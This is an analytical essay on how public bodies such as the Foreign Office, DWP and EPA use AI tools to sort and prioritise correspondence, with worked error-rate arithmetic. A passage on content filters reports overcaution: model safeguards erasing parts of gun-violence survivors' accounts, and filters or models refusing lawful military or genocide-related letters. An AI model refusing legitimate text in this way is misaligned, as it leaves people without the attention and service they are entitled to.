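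Online forms avoid some misreading by making people sort their own requests. This works well for a missed bin collection but badly for a request that crosses categories or that the designer did not expect. A menu has the same gaps as a label set, unless the form also has a free-text box. The legal services lawyers Lipsky describes also fitted people to forms, but their clients could interrupt them.

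A chat assistant can lead people to drop a request before they send it. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils, has launched an AI assistant that explains how to complain and what the Ombudsman can look at, according to an article in Local Government Lawyer by three lawyers at the firm Sharpe Pritchard. Good advice saves people wasted effort, but if the advice is wrong, the person may give up, and the office has no letter to reread.

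### When the sender also uses AI

People increasingly ask a chatbot to write their letter, so the request can change before any public body receives it. Official guidance on this exists for freedom of information (FOI) requests, which people have a legal right to make for information that public bodies hold. In May 2026 the UK regulator for these requests, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, which advises the officials who answer them and draws on what those officials had reported. Requests written with AI can be very long and repetitive, include irrelevant comments and misdirected demands, and make it harder to identify what information the person wants. Some cite ICO decisions or court cases that do not exist.

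Such a request can still be valid. The guidance tells officials to correct legal mistakes politely and to ask the requester about any unclear wording. It also offers text for public bodies' websites that advises people to check that they are asking only for what they want. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) stresses that none of this changes the law.

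Asking for too much may be the most damaging of these distortions, because an authority can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. A tenant who wants one inspection report might send a request, written by a chatbot, for all correspondence about damp since 2015. The authority could refuse it, but would then have to help her narrow it. According to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), UK central government bodies received 20,592 requests in the first three months of 2026. They refused 2,196 because of cost and asked for clarification on another 2,010. The figures don't show how many of these involved AI.

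Complaints written with AI can have similar problems. The Sharpe Pritchard lawyers warn that a chatbot may cite the wrong law, attribute statements to people who never made them, or merge separate incidents into one story. The office's own software could then repeat these errors, even if it summarises the complaint accurately.

Even so, many people benefit from writing with AI. The same lawyers point out that having to write a formal complaint puts off people who have a real grievance but little time, confidence or legal knowledge. Martin Rosenbaum, who trains people in using FOI, writes in *Asking for more* (2026) that AI helps some people discover rights they did not know they had. He adds that people who write only because a chatbot suggested it probably do not know how to prompt it for a short, clear request.

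People who use a chatbot because they struggle with English may also get a somewhat worse letter than fluent writers do. Zhou and colleagues took Chinese speakers' real requests for writing help, generated English versions at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 English requests from the resulting dataset to 34 models. The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror weak vocabulary, organisation and content. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These effects are modest, and another model, which agreed only moderately with human raters, did the scoring.

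A polished letter doesn't necessarily achieve more, either. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that access to an AI writing tool changed the petitions people wrote but did not improve their outcomes. More of the petitions were in American English, which some writers might not have recognised as their own. These results may not carry over to letters, which seek an official's action rather than public support.

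### How many more letters?

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for government services strained by AI. They use "agentic flooding" to mean that AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests, and that this surge substantially strains the service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots.

A search using language models, covering 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, produced 2,288 candidate services. A case entered the final list only if there was a plausible way for AI to make the request easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement from the government or a reputable outside source blaming AI. That left 84 cases in 11 countries. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outsiders such as news organisations did so in the other 26. Requests had become longer or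 more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with 42 showing both changes. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87 percent of cases, people used AI to produce sophisticated text with little effort, then submitted it by hand.

The study cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some the rise began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many separate bodies are unlikely to have all blamed AI by mistake. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because officials in different countries read similar news and may suspect AI whenever a letter is long and formal. But officials can also easily miss AI when people use it to fill in short forms, and the study probably excluded many real cases by requiring a public statement.

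News reports from Britain describe the same strain. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported on 9 November 2026 that councils and caseworkers were struggling to handle more and longer complaints without extra budgets. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) describes a similar surge in Parliament, where writing to an MP used to take time, effort and some knowledge of how government works.

Official counts show that information requests are growing, but the size of the growth depends on what the counts include. UK government departments received 46,545 requests in 2025, 21 percent more than the year before, and Rosenbaum thinks AI was probably one cause. The US federal government received 1,707,197 in its 2025 fiscal year, up 13.7 percent, according to the Office of Information Policy's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. Ireland's total rose 11 percent to 46,277,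 according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 saw further increases in use of Freedom of Information*. That total was 65 percent higher than when the law changed in 2014, and chatbots probably don't explain all of that increase.

The Sharpe Pritchard lawyers cite a steeper British rise, from just under 15,000 requests a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025. Much of that rise is unrelated to chatbots, because the Ministry of Defence had been moving millions of old service records to the National Archives, where requests for them began to count as FOI requests. In early 2026 the total fell by 10 percent, mainly because requests to the Archives dropped. Requests to departments were up by only 239 on a year earlier, or about 2 percent, a smaller rise than the year before.

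### Rationing without deciding to

Lipsky treated the effort of writing a complaint as a form of rationing. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern governments depend on processes that are hard to use, often deliberately so, and that AI undermines this arrangement.

The civic technology charity mySociety, which runs a website for making FOI requests, says in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* that an overwhelmed service may resort to "unconsidered rationing", which recreates the friction that AI removed by limiting access without openly choosing whom to limit. It proposes that services instead choose criteria that fit their purpose and state them. The ICO, for example, uses public benefit to prioritise FOI complaints, and the British Academy allocates some of its funding by lottery among applications that score above a cutoff.

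mySociety also suggests that triage could encourage clear, accurate and concise submissions. That would help officials, but it could disadvantage people who write in a second language or whose chatbot has padded out their letter. An office would have to help people to clarify what they want, as the ICO's guidance does, and not simply send unclear letters to the back of the queue.

Governments responded by making access harder in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, for instance by blocking some internet addresses from a Japanese consultation. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools. The researchers expect barriers such as fees to become the usual response because they are quick to introduce, and warn that such barriers particularly deter poorer people and those less comfortable online. Machine sorting can keep access open, but it may give some letters less attention without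 anyone having chosen that, for example if it misreads dialect more often than standard English.

mySociety's other proposal is to make one person's request useful to many. If forty tenants in the same block write about damp, the council could inspect the whole building instead of handling forty separate repairs. Software that reads every letter could help to find such patterns, provided that the address has survived redaction.

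## Sorting letters into categories and choosing which get no reply

Until recently, clerks chose which letters a public office left unanswered. At the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), software now makes the first choice. The department's correspondence mailbox has received an average of 30,540 emails a month since the tool went live in March 2024, according to *Correspondence Triage*, the department's official record, published in December 2025. The emails come from Parliament and the public, and include letters to ministers, petitions, and visa questions that belong with another department.

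### How the Foreign Office's tool sorts an email

An email must first get through the department's ordinary spam filter. The tool then runs it through a series of prompts, which are written instructions that each set a language model one task. Most of the sorting prompts use GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and simpler ones use the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

One prompt assigns the email a type, which determines whether the department should forward it elsewhere, answer it with a standard reply or log it as a case. Another assigns a theme, such as the UK's relationship with the EU. A third classifies the email's "nature", meaning what the writer is asking, the overall sentiment, or both. The "No Response Required" prompt returns true or false, with its reasoning and a citation. True means the email does not warrant a reply because it contains offensive language or asks no policy question. Other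 software then types the details into the department's case management system.

The correspondence team used to do all this sorting by hand. They still write, sign off and send the replies, and the person assigned to an email can overwrite the tool's choice. FCDO reports that the tool saves several people hours of work every day and helps them spot urgent messages during a crisis, when the mailbox fills up.

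The definition of "No Response Required" contains a good deal of policy. Suppose that a woman writes:

> My brother has been in a police cell abroad for eight months and the embassy has stopped answering my calls. Please can somebody visit him before his hearing on 4 March.

She has asked for help, but not about policy, so the definition, read literally, would leave her without a reply. The actual prompt may well be more detailed, and the tool is meant to handle the public's non-policy enquiries too. But FCDO's record summarises the task without quoting the prompt, so an outsider can't check how it treats her. Anger creates a similar problem. If her next email makes the same request but includes a swear word, somebody has to decide whether she still gets a reply.

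### What 90 percent accuracy would mean

FCDO reports an accuracy of about 0.6 for the email-type prompt, compared with about 0.34 for the old model. In acceptance testing, which users carry out before approving a system, "No Response Required" scored 0.9 and the prompt for the nature of the email scored 1. The department gives no figures for the theme prompts.

The same record lists an accuracy of 0.73 for an email-type classifier, apparently the old model that later scored 0.34. Its 454 training examples were emails that staff had cut down to the part that indicated the category. If the 0.73 came from similarly trimmed examples, nobody had yet tested the model on whole emails, in which people tell a story before they get to the point. FCDO does not explain the drop, so this is a guess. A council buying such a tool should still ask whether the supplier measured its accuracy on complete letters.

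If the test emails resembled the ordinary post, an accuracy of 0.6 would give 12,216 emails a month the wrong type. Many of these mistakes would only cause delay, for example when a visa question goes to the wrong team. An error in "No Response Required" can matter more. At 0.9 the tool would get this many emails wrong:

30,540 × 0.10 = 3,054 a month, or about 36,600 a year

This is not the number of people wrongly left unanswered. Some of the errors would leave a person without a reply, but others would only make an official read an abusive or pointless email. Accuracy counts both the same. To see how much this matters, assume that one email in five, or 6,108 a month, really needs no reply. (The share is invented, because FCDO does not publish it.) The same accuracy of 0.9 then fits very different outcomes:

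| How the 3,054 errors divide | Wrongly marked "no response" | Wrongly kept for a reply | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks too few emails | 0 | 3,054 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Errors divide evenly | 1,527 | 1,527 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The tool marks too many emails | 3,054 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The tool could wrongly mark more than 3,054 emails a month, because the test emails may not have resembled the mailbox. Testers often use equal numbers of emails that need a reply and emails that don't. Suppose they tried 50 of each, and the tool wrongly marked eight of the first kind as needing no reply and failed to mark two of the second. It would score 90 out of 100. In the mailbox, though, 24,432 emails a month would need a reply on the assumption above, and the tool would wrongly mark 16 percent of them, or 3,909.

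FCDO does not say how many emails it used in the test. If the tool got 18 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent.

Finally, FCDO says that staff review every email after the tool has sorted it. The number that matters is therefore:

emails wrongly left unanswered = emails wrongly marked × share of those marks that staff leave in place

If the errors divide evenly and staff catch nine wrong marks in ten, about 153 emails a month go unanswered by mistake. If they catch half, it is about 764. Experiments can measure how often checkers catch wrong marks, but FCDO publishes no figure for its own staff. The number of people affected may be lower or higher than the number of emails, because one person may write three times, and a single wrong judgement about a petition's standard text could affect thousands of people who sent the same words.

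A department could estimate with little work how often the tool wrongly marks emails "no response", by having officials read a few hundred of those emails without seeing the mark and count how many deserved a reply. It would have to do this promptly because the tool deletes its data after 60 days, although the case management system keeps many of the letters. The people affected are unlikely to report the errors themselves. FCDO has entered "N/A" under the heading for appeals, explaining that staff review all emails and that people can still appeal against the response they get, but that right does not help people who get no response.

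### Who writes the list of categories

Under the Foreign Office's access rules, a group of "super users" can edit and delete the email types and themes, while caseworkers can only view them. If a caseworker notices many emails about relatives in foreign jails and the list has no theme for them, she can correct the label on each email, but she has to persuade a super user to change the list.

A Russian federal law divides citizens' appeals to government into complaints, applications and proposals, and *AI Appeals Processor* describes a system that sorts appeals into these three types. Its developer tested several models on 1,500 appeals, using labels checked by a panel of three experts. Individual operators had chosen the right type 67 percent of the time. A version of BERT reached 82 percent, and an older, smaller kind of neural network reached 78 percent. The agency put the smaller model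 into service because it took fewer resources to retrain and an operator would check every label. The average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to about 10.

These results favour the machine, and the operators' 67 percent may be too high, since the experts started from the operators' own labels. The author led the development of the commercial product, which is a reason for some caution. The most useful finding is that 158 of the smaller model's 330 errors were mix-ups between complaints and applications, which overlap in law. A complaint asks the state to restore a violated right. An application can ask for help in exercising a right, report a fault or criticise a public body. The developer read 100 of the errors and found that 42 of the letters had two purposes, such as reporting a broken lift and asking for its repair, so no single label could be correct. The paper concludes that allowing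 several labels would probably help more than a larger model.

The letter about the damp bedroom would cause the same trouble. Its writer reports that an earlier repair failed, which is a complaint, and asks for another, which is an application. An office that sends complaints to one team and applications to another would deal with only half of the letter.

The Russian system also changes the text in ways that could reverse a request. Before classifying an appeal, it deletes very common words, and the standard Russian list of these includes the words for "not". It also reduces verbs to their dictionary form, so "repair this" and "they repaired this" look alike. The tenant's "We do not want to move" would become something close to "want move". The developer acknowledges that the deleted words may carry useful information but did not test the effect of removing them. The loss may be small when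 the system is choosing among three broad types, but it would be serious if the agency used the same stripped text to decide what the writer wanted.

The system also does less well at sorting letters that don't fit any heading. On a separate task with seven subject categories, its F1 score was 84 percent for housing and utilities but 71 percent for "miscellaneous". Whoever writes the list decides which problems get their own category and which go under "miscellaneous". The same is true of the theme lists that officials use for consultation responses.

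### Who writes the instructions

The Foreign Office bought its tool from Ceox, a British IT company, which did all the development in consultation with the department's correspondence and digital teams. So a developer at Ceox, working with officials, presumably wrote the definition of "No Response Required". The department chose Ceox through an existing purchasing agreement, partly because Ceox had already built a similar tool for another department, which saved at least eight months.

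Ceox advertises its earlier work on a tool for the Department of Health and Social Care, where annual enquiries rose from 37,645 to 102,695 during the pandemic. The tool sorted them into general enquiries, ministerial letters, freedom of information requests, and requests by people for their own data. Ceox reports that within a week it was processing over 90 percent of enquiries without staff involvement, a share that can be high even if many labels are wrong. The company also describes one sensible safeguard, in which the classifier rated its confidence in each label and the tool sent low-rated enquiries to a member of staff. FCDO's record mentions no such cutoff, although its staff are meant to look at everything.

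The product is also for sale to other public bodies. Ceox's *Correspondence Handling with Intelligent Automation*, a listing on the government's digital marketplace, describes a service that routes letters, removes spam and suggests standard replies. Selling it more widely could spread good practice, since a category or prompt that works in one department can help another, but it could also spread one developer's idea of spam to offices whose letter writers are quite different.

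Microsoft runs the platform on which Ceox built the tool, and decides which models stay available. It retired GPT-4o there in July 2025 and named GPT-4.1 as the replacement, according to Microsoft's guide to the settings. A prompt that officials had tested on one model then ran on a different one. The newer model is probably better, but a department would need to repeat its tests to know whether it classifies the same letters as "offensive". Microsoft also warns that a model may give different responses to the same prompt, and tells customers to review the results.

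### The room that written rules leave to a model

A prompt can't remove all discretion from sorting letters, because its rules will sometimes conflict or fail to cover a case, and something else must then decide. It can still appear to take discretion away from the clerk, since everyone can read the same instructions.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied this problem at an earlier stage, when companies train models to behave well. Developers show annotators, who may be people or other models, two answers to a question and ask which is better, and the model learns from these preferences. The annotators may have principles to follow, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm", and the researchers call their latitude in applying them "alignment discretion". They borrow the idea from legal theory, where philosophers have long argued over how much freedom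 judges have when the law is unclear.

Their method starts by asking of each principle which of the two answers it favours. It gets a score of +1 for one answer, −1 for the other, and 0 if it favours neither. Three situations are possible:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. The annotator needs no discretion, and a contrary choice counts as arbitrary.
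- **Conflict:** at least one principle scores +1 and another −1. The annotator has to decide which matters more.
- **Indifference:** every principle scores 0, so the annotator can choose freely and no principle explains the choice.

The same scheme fits a sorting prompt. The prompt might have two rules, one marking abusive emails as needing no response and the other marking any email that asks a policy question as needing one. An abusive email without a question is easy to sort, but the rules conflict if the email also asks why the government has not imposed sanctions. Neither rule covers the polite email about the brother in a police cell. The tool must still return true or false, so its answer depends on what the model learned in training.

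Buyl and colleagues measured how often this happens in two public collections of annotated answers, using 21 principles. The principles conflicted for 15 to 20 percent of the pairs of answers. Where they agreed, human annotators went against them 28.9 percent of the time in one collection and 14.4 percent in the other. The researchers then ranked the principles by how often each won a conflict, much as chess ratings rank players, and compared the annotators' ranking with those of several models. GPT-4o ordered 35 percent of the pairs of principles (about 74 of 210) differently from the human annotators in the first collection and 25 percent in the second.

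The study looked at chatbot answers, not letters, and the models it tested are now old. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured, and that judgement also involved discretion. Since the human annotators were often arbitrary, a model that ranks principles differently from them is not necessarily worse. The study still supports the narrower point that two readers can weigh the same written rules differently, and that nobody could detect this from the rules alone.

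Whoever writes the prompt can narrow the gap, for example by adding "if an email is abusive but contains a request, mark it for a reply". Buyl and colleagues caution that new principles reduce indifference but are likely to create more conflict. An office would therefore do better to collect the emails on which officials disagree and decide those cases itself than to try to write a complete set of rules. A prompt is easier to inspect than a clerk's unwritten habits were, but a model applies an odd ruling to the whole mailbox from the day it goes live, whereas a judge's is usually appealed before it spreads.

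### When a content filter refuses the letter

The Foreign Office's prompts also pass through Microsoft's content filter, separate software that scans text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. If the filter flags an email or the model's output as offensive or too sensitive, the model returns nothing useful. The Foreign Office classes these emails as offensive, and staff can then review them. It runs "No Response Required" early in the process to catch offensive material quickly, partly to avoid spending AI credits on it.

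This arrangement sends difficult cases to a person, which is better than losing them. But people write to a foreign ministry about the subjects that filters look for. By default, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models blocks text at "medium" severity, and Microsoft's definition of medium violence includes historical references to genocide and references to terrorist groups, even without endorsement. References to forced labour and domestic servitude count as high severity. Personal experiences of violence are "low", so an account of an assault should get through unless it is graphic. But on these definitions, a calm letter asking the minister to recognise a genocide could be grouped with abusive ones. Microsoft also trained and tested these filters specifically on eight languages, which do not include Arabic, Russian or Ukrainian, and says that quality may vary in others.

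It is unclear how often this happens at the Foreign Office, because the definitions describe the underlying service, while the platform that Ceox used has its own setting for each prompt. Microsoft sets it to "moderate" by default and suggests "low" for prompts that process descriptions of violence. According to a notice that the IT company itelio reposted, customers could generally adjust this setting from 31 January 2026, about six weeks after FCDO published its record. The department may have lowered it since, in which case it, or whoever manages the setting for it, has taken over a choice that Microsoft had made.

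Errors in other automated filters are a reason to check the ones used on letters. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Microsoft's and OpenAI's, and found that they blocked some harmless text and let through some hate speech. Written policies don't solve the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general-purpose models and specialised moderation systems on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, and none reliably matched community members' judgments about which uses were derogatory. All of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

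Models can also refuse text themselves, without a separate filter. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used two small Llama models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The models' built-in safeguards led to parts of the men's accounts dropping out of the analysis, which the paper calls "substantial narrative erasure". Larger models may refuse much less. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asked models about lawful military conduct and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories of military doctrine. GPT-4.1 would therefore probably accept most letters about war, but that doesn't help if the filter blocks a letter before the model can answer.

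The Foreign Office could make the problem visible by giving refused emails their own label, such as "filter could not process", and counting them each month. Staff who open an email labelled "offensive" may expect abuse and read it less generously, which would be unfair to someone whose family has died in a massacre.

### A better-measured case: tips to the EPA

The best evidence for automated sorting comes from the United States, where Majumder, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Not Your Typical Government Tipline*, worked with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). People report pollution on the agency's website, using a form that asks for facts about the incident and has a box for a description. The system sends a tip to the Criminal Division if the person ticks "intentional" or reports certain high-risk features, and otherwise to the Civil Division. Officers in each division then read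 the descriptions, discard tips outside the agency's remit and pass on those that belong to the other division.

Under this system, members of the public unknowingly do much of the triage, and they do it badly. About 84 percent of tips go to the Criminal Division, although only 19 percent are criminal matters. On an average day, officers spend more than an hour removing irrelevant tips and another two hours re-routing and processing the rest.

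The researchers had records of where 19,109 past tips ended up: 12,958 civil, 4,780 criminal and 1,371 irrelevant. They trained Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model, to filter out irrelevant tips and then send the rest to the civil or criminal division, using only the written descriptions. They split the tips into five parts and ran the experiment five times, each time testing on tips the model had not trained on. Then they weighted the results to match a typical year of 5,243 tips.

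The share of tips that went to the right place rose from 31.8 to 82.4 percent. The Criminal Division's workload fell from 4,399 tips a year to 1,132, and the civil matters it had to pass on fell from 1,914 to 298. Training took eight hours on one graphics processor, so cost is unlikely to stop an agency from trying this.

The final paper reports that the filter removed 80.5 percent of irrelevant tips. An abstract by Majumder and colleagues on Stanford Law School's website gives 75.2 percent, probably from an earlier version. The difference is not large compared with the standard deviation of 4.6 points across the five tests.

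About half of the improvement comes from adding a category for irrelevant tips. The old system had no such category, so it got all 1,645 of them wrong every year and could never have scored above 69 percent. In the weighted year, the new system sorts about 2,650 more tips correctly than the old one, and about 1,320 of these are irrelevant tips that it discards. The rest of the gain comes from reading the description instead of relying on the ticked box.

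The new system is worse at sending criminal tips straight to the Criminal Division. It sends 79.2 percent of them there, while the old one sent 98.5 percent because it sent nearly everything there. Most of the rest go to the Civil Division, where an officer can redirect them, so the usual result is a delay. The researchers could lower the threshold for "criminal" until the new system also sent 98.5 percent. Then 41.7 percent of the tips sent to the Criminal Division would belong there, compared with 22.5 percent under the old system.

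Tips that the filter discards are more serious, because no officer would read them. It would wrongly remove about 101 relevant tips a year, or 2.8 percent. Majumder and colleagues read the 159 relevant tips that the filter had discarded in their tests. Thirteen were legitimate criminal matters, including complaints from whistleblowers. Of the 146 civil ones, only 12 seemed to call for action, and most of the others were incoherent, outside the agency's remit or about conspiracy theories such as chemtrails. If the same proportions hold in a typical year, the real loss is closer to 20 tips than 101. However, the researchers themselves judged which civil tips called for action, and officers had originally recorded all 146 as civil matters.

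The experiment used old tips, so it doesn't show how officers would work with the system. It also treats the agency's past decisions as correct. The paper's example of an irrelevant tip is about a generator that runs all day, disturbs the neighbourhood and gives off fumes that keep people awake. An officer who read this as a noise complaint would discard it, but one who noticed the fumes might not. A model trained on the first officer's decisions would learn to discard similar tips.

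Even so, unlike the Foreign Office's record, the study reports the errors in each direction, compares the old and new systems on the same tips, and describes what was in the messages the filter threw away. It also shows that if the EPA considered missing a relevant tip 20 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, it could lower the filter's threshold and lose about 8 relevant tips a year instead of 101. Officers would then have to read 311 more irrelevant tips a year, or about six a week.

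## Ranking letters by urgency: thresholds and who waits

The Foreign Office and EPA systems pick out messages that will get no answer. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, says its staff deal with everything people send, and it uses software to find the messages that can't wait. But an official who opens a letter two weeks late may be unable to help someone who was about to lose their home.

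### Scanning 25,000 letters a day

DWP receives about 25,000 letters a day that are not on one of its own forms, and calls them "whitemail". Neil Couling, a director general at the department, told MPs in February 2025 that "they do all get looked at" but that it takes time to reach them (Work and Pensions Committee, *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants*, 2025). On the day letters arrive, a scanning tool now alerts officials to those that suggest a serious risk.

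DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record published in November 2025, describes how the department screens letters. Software turns the scanned page, including handwriting, into text and removes personal details. The Vulnerability Scanner then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, including financial hardship, domestic abuse and suicide or self-harm. Letters it doesn't flag go to a second tool, which gives each a topic label such as "change of address". An analytics team checks the daily list of flagged letters and passes them to the relevant benefit office or a specialist support team. The list shows only a reference number and a theme, but staff can use the number to call up the original scan.

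The scanner uses Facebook's language model BART-large-MNLI for zero-shot classification, which means sorting text into categories without having trained on examples of those categories. Facebook's researchers trained the model on pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. People had marked whether each hypothesis followed from its premise, contradicted it, or did neither. To sort letters, a developer uses the letter as the premise and turns each category into a hypothesis, such as "This letter is about financial hardship".

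Suppose that a claimant writes:

> The meter is on emergency credit and the kids are eating at my mum's. When will my payment come?

The letter doesn't mention hardship, but a good model should find that the hypothesis follows. It produces a raw score for each of the three possible answers. The usual method ignores the score for "neither" and converts the other two into a number between 0 and 1. If the raw scores were 2.0 for "follows" and 0.5 for "contradicts" (invented figures), the result would be:

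score = e^2.0 ÷ (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82

This letter goes on the day's list if the threshold is 0.8, but waits with the others if it is 0.9. The model scores each letter for all eight kinds of vulnerability, which makes 200,000 scores a day. Even if only one score in a thousand were a false alarm, staff would have up to 200 extra letters to check every day.

The wording of the hypothesis matters too, since "This letter is about financial hardship" and "The writer cannot afford food" may produce different scores for the same letter. DWP's team adjusted what it calls "label synonyms" during testing, so part of deciding who counts as vulnerable was choosing words. The theme also leaves out what the writer wants. This claimant asked when her payment would come, and her question is noticed only because somebody opens the scan.

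### Fifteen invented letters per theme

DWP tested the scanner on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. It reports that the model handled the test set without failure. It measured precision, recall and F1 but gives no figures for them.

A perfect score on 15 letters is weak evidence. A tool that misses one letter in ten on a theme has this chance of catching all 15:

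0.9^15 ≈ 0.21

It would therefore pass about one test in five. A tool that misses 18 percent would still pass about one in twenty. Synthetic letters are probably also easier to classify than real ones. The dummy letters behind the scanner's test data came from DWP's Advanced Customer Support team, who know the signs of vulnerability and would probably have made those signs easy to recognise. Couling told the same committee hearing that claimants often reveal a problem only at the third or fourth contact, once they trust the staff.

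After the launch, staff checked the model's output by hand every day and the team adjusted the thresholds. DWP reports that precision improved. But reading only the flagged letters reveals false alarms, not the letters the scanner missed. To find those, staff would have to read a sample of the unflagged letters, and DWP doesn't say whether they did. Raising a threshold usually improves precision by flagging fewer letters, and it can't catch any letter that a lower threshold would have missed. Precision could therefore have improved while the scanner missed more people.

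The developers came mainly from the consultancy Accenture and worked under DWP project managers. DWP stresses that the tool makes no decisions about benefits, that it was added to the existing casework process without replacing any of it, and that staff assess each case individually. The department gives the same reason for listing no appeal route for the tool. The tool doesn't change what anyone is owed, but a family without food may care as much about when a payment arrives as about its amount.

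Most letter writers have probably never heard of the scanner. The DWP concluded in an internal assessment that they "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative" (Toth, 2025, *AI use for welfare system in doubt*). The charity Turn2us objected to the department processing medical and financial details without people's knowledge. If people knew about the scanner, they might state a danger plainly instead of hinting at it.

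### Flagging Universal Credit messages

DWP has published performance figures for a different tool. People who claim Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people of working age, send their case managers about 2 million messages a month through an online journal. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes software that marks a message in red on the case manager's screen if it may indicate a risk of harm. DWP considered large language models for this but does not currently use them.

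Instead, the software searches each message for a list of words and phrases. Each has a weight, which the developers obtained by training on old messages. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

In an invented example, the total starts at −6 because few messages are urgent, "no food" adds 2.5, and "kids" adds 1. The message "No food for the kids until Friday" then totals −2.5, which gives a probability of 7.6 percent. A threshold of 5 percent would flag it, but one of 10 percent would not. If the claimant typed "no fod", the phrase would not match, and the probability would fall to 0.7 percent.

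DWP acknowledges that non-standard spelling could make the predictions inaccurate. Before training, its developers also removed very rare words, which would include most misspellings. The department responds that the tool only sets priorities and that staff reply to every message.

In 2024 the tool had a precision of 15.3 percent and a recall of 79.7 percent. For every 1,000 urgent messages, this means:

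- urgent messages flagged: 1,000 × 0.797 = 797
- urgent messages not flagged: 1,000 − 797 = 203
- all flagged messages: 797 ÷ 0.153 ≈ 5,209
- false alarms: 5,209 − 797 ≈ 4,412

So about five of every six red messages are not urgent. Even a tool that rarely misjudges ordinary messages can produce that share, because urgent messages are rare. If one message in 1,000 were urgent (DWP doesn't publish the real share), there would be 2,000 urgent messages a month. The tool would flag 1,594 of them, along with about 8,800 of the nearly 2 million ordinary messages, or 0.4 percent. Staff opening journal messages at random would have to read about 1.6 million to find as many urgent ones.

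The tool is also faster than the old process, in which specialist staff took more than 24 hours to add flags by hand. If someone writes that they have been thrown out of their home, flagging the message while they still have somewhere to go justifies several false alarms. The 203 people whose urgent messages get no flag must wait for their case manager to reach them as usual, as did anyone the specialists missed.

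### Why the true recall may be lower

DWP trained the model on 53,635 messages that the specialists had flagged as urgent and a random sample of about 5.35 million others. The specialists had looked only at messages that contained certain keywords, so urgent messages without those keywords may count as ordinary in the training data.

A woman who writes, "Please don't ring me, he checks my phone," may be in danger, although her message contains no obvious keyword. If the specialists who supplied the training labels never saw messages like hers, the model learned to treat them as ordinary. Testers who used the same labels would count a failure to flag her as correct.

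The effect on recall could be large. Assume that for every 1,000 urgent messages with a keyword there are 250 without one, and that the tool catches 797 of the first group but only 50 of the second. Its true recall would be:

(797 + 50) ÷ (1,000 + 250) ≈ 68 percent

The precision would be slightly better than reported, since 50 of the apparent false alarms would actually be urgent. Both the 250 and the 50 are guesses. DWP also doesn't say who decided which messages were urgent when it measured the tool in 2024. If case managers decided after reading everything, the keyword problem would affect the training but not necessarily the published recall.

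Settling the matter would take a lot of reading, because if one message in 1,000 is urgent and the tool works as well as DWP reports, only about one unflagged message in 4,900 is urgent. Specialists would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages to find 20 urgent ones. They could find urgent ones faster among the messages that scored just below the threshold, but messages like the woman's probably score much lower. The department monitors accuracy and precision on a dashboard and can retrain the model if either becomes unacceptable. Neither figure would show whether the tool was missing many people, because urgent messages are too rare for missing them to affect accuracy much, and precision covers only flagged messages.

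A quick response to the woman's message could also put her at risk. She has asked her case manager not to ring, but the red flag shows only that the message is urgent. Anyone who phones her because of the flag, without reading the message first, would miss that request.

### Where to put the threshold

Moving the threshold changes who gets a quick reply. The middle row of this table uses DWP's figures, and the other two use invented but realistic ones. The last column assumes that each false alarm takes a case manager two minutes.

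| Threshold | Urgent messages flagged | Urgent messages not flagged | False alarms | Precision | Staff time on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 600 | 400 | 1,400 | 30% | 47 hours |
| As in 2024 | 797 | 203 | 4,412 | 15.3% | 147 hours |
| Lower | 900 | 100 | 14,100 | 6% | 470 hours |

The higher threshold would save staff 100 hours, but 197 more people in urgent need would lose their flag. Keeping those flags takes about half an hour of staff time per person, which most people would think worthwhile. With the lower threshold, the tool would find another 103 people in urgent need, and each would take about three hours of staff time. That may still be worthwhile if the danger is suicide, but not if it is a late bus fare.

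The two minutes are a simplification. Case managers read every message anyway, so a false alarm mostly changes the order in which they read. It mainly hurts other claimants, whose messages wait while the case manager deals with those flagged by mistake. If too much of the screen is red, case managers also can't use the colour to decide where to start.

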